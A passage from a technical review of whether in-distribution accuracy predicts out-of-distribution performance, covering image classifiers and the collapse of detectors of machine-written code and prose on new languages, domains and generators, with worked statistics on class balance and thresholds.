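| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, collected in a similar way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs), pre-trained models | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
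| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

When the researchers varied model size, regularisation, training time or the amount of training data on CIFAR-10, the models' two scores changed but stayed on the line. The bound by Ben-David and colleagues does not imply such a regular pattern, since it only limits how far apart the two scores can be.

Miller and colleagues also give a simple model that produces such a line. In training, each class is a round Gaussian cloud with spread σ, centred at μ or −μ. In the new data, the centre becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the spread becomes γσ. For a linear classifier with weights θ,

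Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

If the classifier is chosen independently of Δ, the last term shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. As it shrinks, all such linear classifiers approach the same line, with slope α/γ.

Almost all this evidence comes from images. For text, Miller and colleagues mention that re-collected test sets for SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, gave the same pattern. But re-collecting a dataset by the original procedure probably preserves many of its cues.

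### Ranking and level

When the models' scores fall close to a line, a developer can tell which model will do best on the new data, but even that model may do poorly. The two invented lines below have the same slope and fit their points perfectly (R² = 1).

| In-distribution accuracy | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accuracy, a = 0.7 and b = 0 | 81.5% | 87.5% | 94.8% |
| New accuracy, a = 0.7 and b = −1.5 | 27.3% | 36.4% | 55.1% |

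The ranking is the same on both lines, but the second shift makes every model inaccurate. All the standard models in Taori and colleagues' study also did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set. To predict the out-of-distribution score itself, a developer needs a and b, and estimating them normally requires testing some models on labelled examples from the new source.

Ranking and level also lead to different measures of robustness. Taori and colleagues give the example of a model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new data, but it loses 14 points instead of 5. They define a model's effective robustness as

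ρ(f) = new accuracy of f − β(in-distribution accuracy of f)

where β is the new accuracy that the line predicts. A model with a positive ρ does better than its in-distribution score would suggest. Among the more accurate models, those with a clearly positive ρ on the re-collected photographs had mostly been trained on far more data, and even for them the gain was only about one or two points. A positive ρ alone is not enough, because a change to the training method can raise ρ while lowering both accuracies.

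Detectors of machine-written text sometimes score higher on new data than on data like their training set. *HACo-Det* (2025) tested detectors that look for machine-written passages in jointly written texts. When trained on academic papers or Wikipedia, nearly all of them did better on other domains than on the training domain, perhaps because the other domains were easier. Fine-tuned detectors still generalised worst overall. When the class proportions change as well as the domain, accuracy can be a poor measure of performance both in and out of distribution, and *Data Curation Matters* (2025) plots macro-F1 instead.

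### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found no linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from a new hospital. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, so random seeds were not the only cause.

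The fit was also poor for CIFAR-10 pictures with ordinary Gaussian noise added, with an R² of 0.44. The R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the pictures. The paper's theory predicts this difference, but it does not explain why artificial fog gives a good fit.

The relation can also reverse. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks pre-trained with different seeds and retrained only the last layer on Camelyon17, with ten seeds per network and between one and ten passes over the data. Within nearly every network, longer training raised in-distribution accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy at the new hospital.

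The inverse pattern became much clearer when the researchers also trained classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features as one another. At first both scores rose together, but beyond a certain point only the in-distribution score kept rising. The pattern disappeared when the researchers pooled the ten networks and kept only the standard classifiers trained for ten passes. These classifiers had similar in-distribution scores but widely varying out-of-distribution scores, so they formed a vertical line when plotted. Earlier studies could have missed inverse patterns in the same way, especially if they kept only the models with the best in-distribution scores.

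Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns in four of five further datasets. One was a text dataset from the WildTime benchmark, which tests how well classifiers perform as data changes over time. Teney and colleagues also cite results by Gokhale and colleagues, which show an inverse pattern on three language inference benchmarks with severe shifts but a positive one on question answering, where the shifts were milder. Teney and colleagues do not claim to know how common inverse patterns are. They prove that, in linear regression, adding a cue lowers the loss on familiar data but raises it on new data if the cue's relation to the target changes enough between the two.

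Labelling errors can also reverse the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label. With correct labels, the two scores rose together. With 50% label noise, the correlation was negative among networks that had memorised every training example. It was positive, though weaker than with correct labels, among networks that had not fully memorised the data because of early stopping, stronger regularisation or a smaller size. Noise of 50% is extreme, but the same reversal appeared on coloured digits at the higher noise levels they tried.

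Their explanation is that a model memorises wrong labels by giving weight to irrelevant features. For a linear classifier, let k be the number of irrelevant features with non-zero weights, and let m and M be the smallest and largest sizes of those weights. Let g measure how strongly the average shift points against them, σ how much the shift varies and C the largest score the classifier gives to any positive example. Under the theorem's conditions, the chance that the shift turns a positive prediction into a negative one is at least

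1 − exp(−k · (mg − C/k)² / (2σ²M²))

With m = M = σ = 1, g = 0.5 and C = 5, this is 46% for 20 irrelevant features and 98% for 50. More training data contains more wrong labels to memorise. In the researchers' linear experiments with label noise, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy on the new data.

### Whether the benchmarks test for shortcuts

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular benchmarks give a tight line because their new data do not include harmful changes in the cues, so the line is not evidence that shortcuts rarely matter in practice. If a cue still points to the right label, relying on it helps on both test sets. Such a benchmark can test how a model handles other changes, but not whether it has learned a shortcut.

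An average over all the new examples can also hide a failure on some of them. Suppose model A scores 80% on four-fifths of the new examples and 40% on the remaining fifth, where a cue has reversed. Model B, which has the higher in-distribution score, scores 86% and 30%. B is ahead overall, 74.8% to 72%, although it is worse where the cue misleads. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches for such subsets. In widely used benchmarks, it found groups of related examples for which the positive relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores did not hold. Because the method searches for these groups, its results show that they exist, but not that a user will encounter them in the same proportions.

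In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven language models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on 128 examples from SNLI and tested them on seven other datasets. They used two labels, so chance accuracy was 50%. Average accuracy on SNLI ranged from 80.4% to 98.0%, a much wider spread than in the seed experiments. The rank correlations below are calculated from the published averages.

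| New test set | Accuracy of the seven models | Rank correlation with SNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 61–86% | 0.93 |
| RTE | 56–71% | 0.86 |
| SciTail | 55–77% | 0.54 |
| ANLI | 51–65% | 0.31 |
| HANS | 51–67% | 0.29 |
| WNLI | 50–74% | −0.04 |
| PAWS | 49–70% | −0.11 |

With only seven models, correlations below about 0.79 could easily be due to chance. Still, the models' SNLI scores predicted their ranking well on MultiNLI and RTE but not on HANS, ANLI and PAWS, three datasets designed to be hard for models that rely on superficial cues. The largest OPT model averaged 96.1% on SNLI and 86.0% on MultiNLI but 49.7% on PAWS.

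Boglioni and colleagues also asked whether success on one out-of-distribution test set predicts success on another. They followed each model through fine-tuning and removed the part of each out-of-distribution score that the in-distribution score could explain. The correlations between the remaining parts were inconsistent. Two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively for another, so a single out-of-distribution test is weak evidence of general robustness.

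### Estimating the new score without labels

Fitting the line normally requires labelled examples from the new source. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), by Baek and colleagues, describes a way to avoid this for neural networks. It uses the agreement between two models, which is the share of inputs to which they give the same label and can be measured without knowing the correct labels. The paper reports that when accuracies lie on a line, agreements lie on a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. A developer can therefore estimate a and b from the agreement between pairs of models and use them to predict accuracy on the new source.

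Suppose one pair of models agrees on 88% of in-distribution inputs and 70% of out-of-distribution inputs, and another pair agrees on 94% and 78%. On the probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.65 and an intercept of −0.24. The line predicts that a model with 92% in-distribution accuracy will have 75% out-of-distribution accuracy. A real estimate would use many more pairs.

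The method is unreliable when the models share a shortcut, because they can all agree on the wrong answer. The 100 copies of BERT averaged about 1% accuracy on the passive sentences in HANS. There are only two possible answers, so two copies can disagree only when one of them is right. On average, two copies must therefore have agreed on at least about 98% of these sentences.

No method without labels can avoid this problem completely, as the earlier example of two target populations with identical unlabelled programs showed. The paper that introduced the method does not claim that the relation holds for every shift. A poor fit between agreements is a useful warning, but a good fit does not guarantee that the relation holds.

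### When the score is informative

Differences among the compared models can explain the conflicting results. In Miller and colleagues' formula, models lie on the same line if the last term, θ·Δ/‖θ‖, is about the same for all of them. A random shift meets this condition, but reversing a cue makes the term more negative the more a model relies on that cue.

The table shows results from the same Gaussian model, with a core feature that would give 85% accuracy on its own and a cue that would give 95% on its own. The cue is reversed in the new data. The "noisy" models also give weight to irrelevant inputs, as a poorly trained model might, enough to halve both probit scores. Each cell shows in-distribution accuracy, then accuracy on the new data.

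| Weight on the cue, relative to the core feature | Noisy model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.8% → 69.8% | 85.0% → 85.0% |
| 0.25 | 75.9% → 61.9% | 92.0% → 72.8% |
| 0.5 | 79.7% → 53.8% | 95.2% → 57.6% |
| 1 | 82.8% → 41.5% | 97.1% → 33.4% |

In each column, the models differ in how much they use the cue, and those with better in-distribution scores have worse out-of-distribution scores. In each row, the models differ only in noise. In the first three rows, both scores rise together as noise falls. In the last row, the cue outweighs the core feature, so reducing the noise makes the out-of-distribution score worse. The same shift can therefore produce a positive correlation between the two scores, a negative one or none, depending on which models a study includes.

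The spread of in-distribution scores matters as well. Suppose the new score equals the in-distribution score plus a constant and some unrelated variation. If v is the standard deviation of the in-distribution scores and s that of the unrelated variation, the correlation between the two scores is

r = v / √(v² + s²)

When s is 2 percentage points, r is 0.98 for a varied collection of models with v = 10, but 0.12 for copies with v = 0.25. If s were 12 points, the standard deviation that McCoy and colleagues measured on lexical overlap, r would be only 0.64 even for the varied collection.

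The in-distribution score is thus a good guide to how models will rank on new data if two conditions hold. The shift must not reverse or remove cues that some of the models use more than others, and the gaps between the models' scores must be large compared with the variation the shift adds. Knowing how the new data differ from the old helps to judge the first condition. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), a study of detectors of machine-written text, found that a detector trained on one language model's writing tended to do better on another's when the two models' writing was harder to tell apart (r = 0.755).

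Khamitov's code detector and UCSC-NLP's do not meet the second condition, since their in-distribution scores differ by only 0.005 while their scores on new data differ by about 0.6. Even a small labelled sample from the new languages and domains would have been more informative than a larger validation set from the original source.

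## Detectors of machine-written code and text on new languages, domains and generators

Khamitov's data come from SemEval-2026 Task 13, part of a yearly series of language-processing competitions. In Subtask A, a detector must decide whether a person or a language model wrote a given program. The Association for Computational Linguistics' call for participation, *SemEval-2026 Task 13*, gives the example of a system trained on competitive programming that has to recognise machine-written code in GitHub repositories.

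### The data of Subtask A

The training set has 500,000 programs, all solving algorithmic problems. Python accounts for 91.5% of them, C++ for 4.7% and Java for 3.9%. A validation set of 100,000 programs covers the same three languages. The official test set has another 500,000 programs and adds five languages and two domains, where "domain" means the purpose of the code. Khamitov lists four combinations:

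| | Algorithmic problems | Research and production code |
|---|---|---|
| **C++, Python, Java** | Language and domain seen | Only the domain new |
| **Go, PHP, C#, C, JavaScript** | Only the language new | Language and domain new |

The test data also include programs from new generators, programs that a person and a model wrote together, and programs meant to fool detectors. The rules forbid extra training data and models already fine-tuned to detect machine-written code, but allow general pre-trained models. The organisers kept the labels of the official test set secret and released 1,000 labelled test programs for analysis.

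### Four direct classifiers

Khamitov trained several direct classifiers and scored them on the validation set and the 1,000 labelled programs.

| Direct classifier | Validation macro-F1 | Out-of-distribution macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with a linear support vector machine | 0.970 | 0.300 |
| Handcrafted statistics with a random forest or support vector machine | 0.968 | 0.324–0.380 |
| CodeBERT | 0.988 | 0.403 |
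| ModernBERT | 0.988 | 0.243 |

Every classifier's score fell by at least 0.58 from validation to out-of-distribution data. The two encoders tied for the best validation score, but one had the highest out-of-distribution score in the table and the other had the lowest, so a developer could not have used validation scores to choose between them.

Khamitov attributes much of the failure to the dominance of Python in the training set, but that cannot fully explain ModernBERT's result. ModernBERT had the lowest score even though Khamitov trained it on a balanced subset of 60,000 programs, with 10,000 human-written and 10,000 machine-written in each of the three languages.

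The sharp drop in all the classifiers' scores is more certain than the differences between them. The thesis reports no repeated runs, so the effect of the random seed is unknown. The labelled sample contains only 223 machine-written programs, which gives the recall for that class a standard error of up to 3.3 percentage points. Khamitov also tested five other methods on both the labelled sample and the official test set. They scored 0.01 to 0.08 lower on the official set, perhaps partly because Khamitov had tuned some decision thresholds on the sample. Errors of that size could change the ranking of the direct classifiers but could not explain a loss of 0.58.

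### The same test on a larger scale

*AICD Bench* has a very similar task, with 500,000 training programs in Python, Java and C++ and a million test programs in eight languages. It compares six trained encoders, which read up to 512 tokens of each program, with several classifiers trained on word counts. One of the word-count classifiers, CatBoost, adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. The scores are macro-F1, in per cent.

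| Detector | Macro-F1 on new data |
|---|---|
| Support vector machine on TF-IDF | 43.05 |
| Logistic regression on TF-IDF | 37.10 |
| DeBERTa | 34.13 |
| RoBERTa | 31.88 |
| ModernBERT | 30.61 |
| CatBoost on TF-IDF | 29.40 |
| CodeBERT | 28.64 |
| CodeT5+ | 28.08 |
| UniXcoder | 25.51 |

The support vector machine beat all six encoders but did slightly worse than random guessing. *AICD Bench* suggests that complex models overfit more to spurious correlations, and that naming habits give word counts an advantage. The other classifiers' results weaken both explanations. CatBoost used the same word counts as the support vector machine and scored 14 points lower, so the features alone do not explain the result. The two best encoders were pre-trained mainly on ordinary text, but these are single scores, and the gaps between neighbouring encoders are small.

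Khamitov's thesis and *AICD Bench* both found the collapse, but they ranked the models differently. CodeBERT did better than the word-count model and much better than ModernBERT in the thesis, but worse than both in *AICD Bench*. The two results are also not independent, because both datasets draw on Droid, an earlier collection of about a million programs. A cue that Droid's makers introduced by accident could affect both.

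A collapse of this size is also not inevitable under the competition's rules, as the UCSC-NLP entry's 0.845 shows.

### New languages and new domains

*AICD Bench* measures the effects of language and domain separately. The table gives the mean macro-F1 across the detectors tested, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| | Domain seen | Domain new |
|---|---|---|
| **Language seen** | 0.63 (0.30) | 0.20 (0.08) |
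| **Language new** | 0.42 (0.12) | 0.21 (0.07) |

A new language alone lowers the average by 0.21, and a new domain alone lowers it by 0.43. Once the domain is new, changing the language as well makes no difference. But the scores in the right-hand column are close to what a detector gets by answering "machine" almost every time, so they had little room to fall further, and the result does not show that a new language is harmless in production code.

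The average of 0.63 in the most familiar condition understates how well the encoders did, because it includes classical models that did badly in every condition. The encoders recognised machine-written programs almost perfectly there, so their scores fell further in the other conditions than the averages suggest. They fell sharply even when only the language was new.

*CoDet-M4* (Orel, Azizov and Nakov, 2025), an earlier benchmark, reports better results on new languages. It contains about 500,000 programs in C++, Java and Python, roughly half of them machine-written. The human-written programs came from the contest sites LeetCode and Codeforces and from GitHub, so the training data already included some ordinary software. Five language models wrote the rest. The researchers removed comments and documentation text, then trained three encoders, along with two classifiers that used handcrafted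 statistics.

The test on new languages used 6,388 programs in C#, Go, JavaScript and PHP. The test on new domains used 5,451 short pieces of code, some from MBPP, a set of beginners' Python exercises, and others cut from longer GitHub files. The first three columns show macro-F1 in per cent. The last column shows the percentage of 126 machine-written programs that each detector recognised as such. These programs came from a separate collection and were written by seven code generators.

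| Detector | Familiar data | New languages | New domains | Separate generator test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 98.65 | 88.96 | 55.01 | 87.30 |
| CodeT5 | 98.35 | 71.47 | 58.22 | 65.87 |
| CodeBERT | 95.70 | 58.78 | 43.16 | 50.00 |
| CatBoost | 88.78 | 53.42 | 50.62 | 85.71 |
| Support vector machine | 72.19 | 28.68 | 38.66 | 80.16 |

The five detectors ranked in the same order on new languages as on familiar data, giving a rank correlation of 1.0. The correlation is 0.8 for new domains and 0.2 for the separate generator test. With only five detectors, these correlations are rough, but they contradict the general claim that the in-distribution score never predicts robustness. As in the comparisons of image classifiers, the detectors' scores on familiar data range widely, from 72% to 99%, whereas the scores of Khamitov's direct classifiers lie within 0.02 of each other. UniXcoder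 and CodeT5 were only 0.3 points apart on familiar data but 17 points apart on new languages.

New domains hurt the three encoders more than new languages did, which agrees with *AICD Bench*. The support vector machine was hurt more by new languages. Its inputs were handcrafted statistics, and statistics such as indentation depth or the share of punctuation can differ greatly between Python and PHP programs that do the same thing.

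All 126 programs in the test on separate generators are machine-written, so a detector that flagged everything would get a perfect score. UniXcoder still recognised most of them, but the test does not show how many human-written programs the detector would have flagged. Some of the seven generators are also other versions of models in the training data.

### Human-written code bears most of the errors

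Macro-F1 does not show which class a detector gets wrong, but Orel and colleagues also report accuracy and average recall, and together these determine the recall for each class. Let r_m be the recall for machine-written code and r_h the recall for human-written code. For UniXcoder on the new domains, with 3,768 machine-written and 1,683 human-written snippets:

- (r_m + r_h) / 2 = 0.5711
- (3,768 · r_m + 1,683 · r_h) / 5,451 = 0.7281

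Solving gives r_m ≈ 0.98 and r_h ≈ 0.16, so on new domains UniXcoder caught nearly all the machine-written snippets but also flagged 84% of the human-written ones. These values reproduce the published macro-F1 of 55.0%. The same calculation for new languages gives recalls of 93% and 85%, so the errors were spread more evenly. The CodeBERT detector of Subhiksha G and colleagues also erred towards labelling human-written code as machine-written.

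*AICD Bench* examined the programs that every detector misclassified and found that all were human-written. It concludes that the detectors identify machine-written code effectively but cannot handle the variety of human code. This finding would be less informative if the analysis included the six detectors built on syntax-tree features. Their scores match those of a detector that labels every program machine-written, so with them included, no machine-written program could have been misclassified by every detector. The reconstructed recalls for UniXcoder do not have this problem, and they support the same conclusion.

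A likely reason is that the human-written code in the training set of Task 13 or *AICD Bench* consists of contest solutions. A detector can learn to label contest-style code as human-written and everything else as machine-written. It would then score very well on the validation set but misclassify most production code written by people.

### Which cues the detectors use

*AICD Bench* traced the coefficients of its support vector machine back to individual words and short sequences. Names such as "answer", "output", "result", "tests" and "index" indicated machine-written code, while short names such as "li", "nums", "pos", "a1" and "cur" indicated human-written code. According to the paper, the model did comparatively well on new languages because programmers can use these names in any language.

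The same names may be much less reliable cues in a new domain. Someone solving a contest problem has little reason to write more than "li", because nobody else will maintain the program, but may well write "result" or "index" in production code that colleagues will read. The cue can therefore still work in a new language but reverse in a new domain, which would fit the large effect of domain in the table of averages. The published coefficients cannot confirm this, because they describe the training data and not how often people use these names in production code.

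For the encoders, the team used SHAP, which divides a model's output among the input's tokens. Each token's share estimates the average change in output when that token is added to different subsets of the others. The encoders gave a lot of weight to boilerplate from contest programs, such as "#include", "#define", "class Solution" and typical loops. In new domains, explanatory or demonstration tokens, including "summary", "TreeNode" and the comment marker "//", often wrongly pushed the output towards "machine". The team shows typical examples rather than counts, so it is unclear how many errors these tokens account for.

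Whitespace is another strong cue. In *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest on handcrafted features of 500,000 programs from a mostly Python benchmark. It reached an F1 of 0.971 on 100,000 further programs. The features that best separated the classes were the average number of leading spaces, the average number of leading tabs and the share of blank lines, followed by an estimate of nesting depth. The first three are surface cues, since an automatic formatter can change them without altering what the program does.

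Nirob and colleagues also trained classifiers on the output of CodeBERT, with CodeBERT's weights fixed, and reached an F1 of 0.965. They suggest that this approach is more robust to distribution shift, but their experiments do not test that because they did not hold out any language or domain. Khamitov's classifiers on handcrafted statistics are a closer test of whitespace and similar formatting cues, and their scores fell from 0.968 to 0.380 at best.

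The role of comments is harder to assess. Kupfer, Hader and colleagues (2026), in *WWTC@UniA at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, found that comments and other natural-language text in a program help to identify which family of language models wrote it. That is a different task from detecting machine-written code, since a comment can distinguish two models without distinguishing either from a person. A detector can achieve a high in-distribution score without comments, as UniXcoder did when it reached 98.65% on the *CoDet-M4* data with comments removed, but it may still rely on them when they are available.

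Kupfer and colleagues also examined the vectors that their fine-tuned ModernBERT computes for each program. The vectors for human-written programs clustered by programming language, so the network had kept a good deal of information about the language. This does not prove that its decisions depended on that information.

### One production file in a word-count detector

This example, with an invented file and weights, shows how such cues can add up. A programmer writes a JavaScript file that totals the orders in a web shop. The file has a comment above each function and uses the names "result", "index" and "output", as well as "cur" for the current order. The detector is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, trained on contest programs. The table shows each term's contribution to the total. If the total is above zero, the detector classifies the file as machine-written.

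| Term | Production file | Contest solution by the same programmer |
|---|---|---|
| "result" | +0.8 | – |
| "//" | +0.6 | – |
| "index" | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| "output" | +0.4 | – |
| "cur" | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| "nums" | – | −0.9 |
| "li" | – | −0.6 |
| Constant | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| **Total** | **+1.4** | **−1.9** |

The detector gives the production file a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1.4)) = 80% of being machine-written and the contest solution only 13%, although the same person wrote both. It would have classified every such contest solution in the validation set correctly.

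The new language matters less than the new domain in this example. A symbol such as JavaScript's "=>" that does not occur in the training programs is not in the detector's vocabulary, so it adds nothing to the total. The error comes from familiar words that people use differently in production code. A fine-tuned encoder could also misjudge the unfamiliar symbols, because it processes them but has not learned from contest programs what they imply about the author.

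If the programmer renames "result" and "output" to names outside the vocabulary and deletes the comments, the program still does the same thing, but the total drops to −0.4 and the label changes to "human". This assumes the weights of the other terms stay the same, though in practice they would shift slightly.

*AICD Bench* includes a similar-looking real example, a short human-written Java class that imitates a C++ error-handling mechanism and has one explanatory comment and a few very simple methods. Every detector gave it a label other than "human", which the paper explains only by saying that the class looks too much like boilerplate. The example comes from a different task, in which the detectors also had to recognise mixed authorship and deliberate imitation of human code.

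Some errors involve familiar kinds of code. The three human-written programs the team shows from the binary task are all in Python and look like contest solutions. Two are only a few lines long, and the team notes that such short programs contain little evidence of who wrote them.

### Machine-written prose

Detectors of machine-written prose are subject to the same kinds of shift. According to Khamitov's review, M4, a benchmark that covers several languages and domains such as news and scientific writing, showed that detectors perform poorly on unseen domains and generators. More recent results vary with what changes between training and test.

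*DeSegMa-IT at EVALITA 2026* (Puccetti, Pedrotti and Esuli, 2026) describes a competition that changed the generators between training and test but kept the domain fixed. The human-written texts in both sets were articles from two Italian newspapers, *la Repubblica* and *il Giornale*. Language models wrote the machine-written articles from the headlines of real ones. Four models, including Qwen3-4B and a small version of Gemma 3, wrote those in the training set. The published list for the test set has four others, including a larger Gemma 3, although the discussion of the results mentions some overlap. The organisers also removed machine-written articles whose perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, was far from the average for human-written articles. This made the two classes harder to tell apart.

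| System | Accuracy | Machine-written articles caught | Human-written articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Descenders | 94.6% | 89.7% | 0.5% |
| Kenji-Endo | 94.3% | 90.3% | 1.8% |
| UniTor | 92.9% | 86.2% | 0.4% |
| Nicla | 92.4% | 86.0% | 1.1% |
| Stochastic Gradient Descenders | 92.2% | 84.7% | 0.3% |

These scores look far better than those for code, and the errors are mostly of the opposite kind. The detectors rarely flagged human-written articles but missed between a tenth and a sixth of the machine-written ones. False alarms were probably rare because the human-written articles came from the same newspapers as before, so what the detectors had learned about them still applied. In the tests on code, a new domain changes the human-written programs as well, and most of the known errors are human-written programs flagged as machine-written.

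A detector can also have high overall accuracy while missing many of the texts from one generator. Puccetti and colleagues found an average recall of more than 90% for articles by Llama-3.3-70B and the larger Gemma 3, which were pre-trained mainly on English. For models pre-trained from scratch on Italian, recall was close to 50%. If half of a test set were machine-written, with equal shares from four generators, missing half of one generator's articles would lower overall accuracy by only 6.25 percentage points, but someone who used only that generator would evade detection half the time.

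The competition does not show how much the detectors' scores fell, because the overview gives no score on new articles by the training generators. The difference between generators is still informative, since the same detectors were tested on all of them with the same type of article. However, this difference does not prove that the language of pre-training is responsible. The models also differ in size and many other respects, and some detectors missed text by Llama-3.1-8B too, although its pre-training was mostly in English.

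Pangram, a commercial detector, took part without training on the competition's data. It flagged none of the human-written articles and detected 77.9% of the machine-written ones, for an accuracy of 88.9%. UniTor added 14,000 articles to its training set, half of them translated from RAID, an English benchmark from 2024. Even with this extra data, which the rules did not allow, it came third. Since the systems also used different pre-trained networks, neither result isolates the effect of the training data.

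The results from *HACo-Det* and *Hitting a Moving Target* also varied with the domain and the generator. A single figure for the performance loss on "unseen generators" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which generators the test compares.

### Why a drop does not identify a cue

A natural shift changes many properties of the data at once. The training and test data of Task 13 differ in language, domain, generators and class proportions, and probably also in program length and number of comments. If each of these six properties could only be "old" or "new", there would be 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and comparing a validation score with a single test score covers two of them.

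The four conditions in *AICD Bench* are an improvement, but "domain" still combines several properties. Production code differs from contest solutions in its names, comments, libraries and layout, and any of these could cause the large effect of domain. *CoDet-M4* defines a domain by both where the code was published and what form it takes, so its new domains include code cut from the middle of files. Orel and colleagues suggest that UniXcoder failed there because such snippets lack the structure of complete functions and classes. If so, it failed because information was missing rather than because it relied on a cue that had reversed.

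The results for PHP show how easy it is to explain such differences after the fact. *AICD Bench* reports that detectors did worst on PHP and attributes this to a syntax unlike that of the other languages. *CoDet-M4* reports that UniXcoder did best on PHP among the new languages, with a macro-F1 of 96.2%, which it attributes to PHP's resemblance to Python. JavaScript was the hardest language there, at 81.5%. Similarity of syntax alone cannot account for both PHP results. The PHP programs in the two benchmarks probably differed in other ways, such as their source or the models that wrote the machine-written half.

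Khamitov concludes that shortcut learning caused the collapse of the direct classifiers. The high validation scores and the cues found in similar detectors make this plausible, but Khamitov does not change one cue at a time and measure the effect on the direct classifiers' labels. For a more direct test, researchers could take human-written production files that a detector flags, reformat the whitespace, shorten the names or delete the comments in separate copies of each file, and count how often each edit changes the label. They would also need to make the same edits to machine-written files, because a detector that labels any edited file "human" has not become more accurate.

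## How much of the collapse in code detection comes from class balance and thresholds

Macro-F1 can fall for reasons other than shortcut learning. Machine-written programs make up 52.3% of Khamitov's training set but only 22.3% of the labelled test sample, and that difference alone changes the macro-F1 of almost any detector. The decision threshold can also be wrong for the new data, even if the detector still gives machine-written programs higher scores than human-written ones. The calculations below are rough estimates of both effects, reconstructed from the published results except where a source is named.

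### Scores without any detection

If a share π of the programs is machine-written, a detector that always answers "machine" has a macro-F1 of π/(1 + π), and one that always answers "human" has (1 − π)/(2 − π). When π is 22.3%, these formulas give the 0.182 and 0.437 calculated earlier. Khamitov's direct classifiers scored 0.243 to 0.403, all below both the detector that always answers "human" and a fair coin (0.458).

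In *AICD Bench*, always answering "human" scores 43.83%, which implies that 22.0% of the test programs are machine-written. Always answering "machine" would then score 18.02%. The six syntax-tree detectors mentioned earlier have exactly this score, so they must have labeled practically all of the million test programs machine-written.

A detector can score higher than the coin without any information about authorship. If it flags programs at random, its expected macro-F1 is highest when it flags exactly the share π, and that maximum is about 0.5 whatever π is. So 0.5 is a better baseline than the coin for any detector whose developer has adjusted the threshold.

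When machine-written programs are rare, macro-F1 also favors classifiers that flag few programs. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, flag a program if more than 30% of its lines look like ordinary language instead of code. On the training data, this rule caught 10.3% of the machine-written programs and flagged 0.1% of the human-written ones. If those rates held on Khamitov's sample, the rule alone would have a macro-F1 of about 0.54, higher than any of the direct classifiers, even though it would miss nine out of ten machine-written programs.

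### The effect of the class balance

If Khamitov's CodeBERT had recognised 98.8% of each class on the test sample, in line with its validation score, it would have missed about 3 of the 223 machine-written programs and flagged about 9 of the 777 human-written ones. Its macro-F1 would have been 0.983. Even if all its validation errors had been on human-written programs, the new class mix would have lowered the score only to 0.973. No class mix could bring a detector with 98.8% recall on both classes down to 0.403. When one class is so rare that its F1 approaches zero, the F1 for the other class stays near 1, so the average stays above 0.49.

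The recalls themselves must have changed. Khamitov reports an accuracy of 0.412 and a macro-F1 of 0.403 for CodeBERT on the sample. Both figures can be correct only if the detector labelled about 145 machine-written and 267 human-written programs correctly, a recall of 65% for machine-written code and 34% for human-written code. The table shows the macro-F1 for each combination of recalls and class mix.

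| | 52.3% machine-written | 22.3% machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| 98.8% recall on both classes | 0.988 | 0.983 |
| 65% recall on machine-written code, 34% on human-written | 0.488 | 0.403 |

Switching to the new class mix lowers the score by 0.005 if the detector still works and by 0.085 once it has failed. Class balance therefore accounts for between 1% and 15% of the total fall of 0.585, depending on which change comes first.

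The class mix matters more when comparing detectors of middling quality. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* reports a test recall of 0.938 for machine-written code and 0.760 for human-written code, and its precisions imply a roughly even mix of classes. On Khamitov's mix, a detector with those recalls would score about 0.77 instead of 0.845, which is still far above the direct classifiers. High scores are also possible on the official test set, where the detector in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken, 2026) reached 0.789.

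### Flags that carry almost no information

Khamitov's CodeBERT flagged about 655 of the 1,000 programs, and 22.1% of those were machine-written, compared with 22.3% of the whole sample. It caught 65% of the machine-written programs. The CodeBERT detector of Subhiksha G and colleagues caught 88%, but its flags were just as uninformative. On the counts reconstructed earlier, 23.9% of the programs it labelled "human" were machine-written, slightly more than among those it flagged. Its published F1 of 0.353 for the machine class is below the 0.365 that a detector would get by flagging every program.

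If a detector's flags are unrelated to authorship, its recalls for the two classes add up to 1, however many programs it flags. The sum is about 0.99 for both CodeBERT detectors, so neither distinguishes the classes at its chosen threshold, although they differ in how often they label programs "machine".

Subhiksha G and colleagues list insufficient training as a cause, along with domain mismatch and unfamiliar syntax, and recommend training for more epochs. More epochs seem unlikely to help much, because the model already had an F1 of 0.9935 on its training data.

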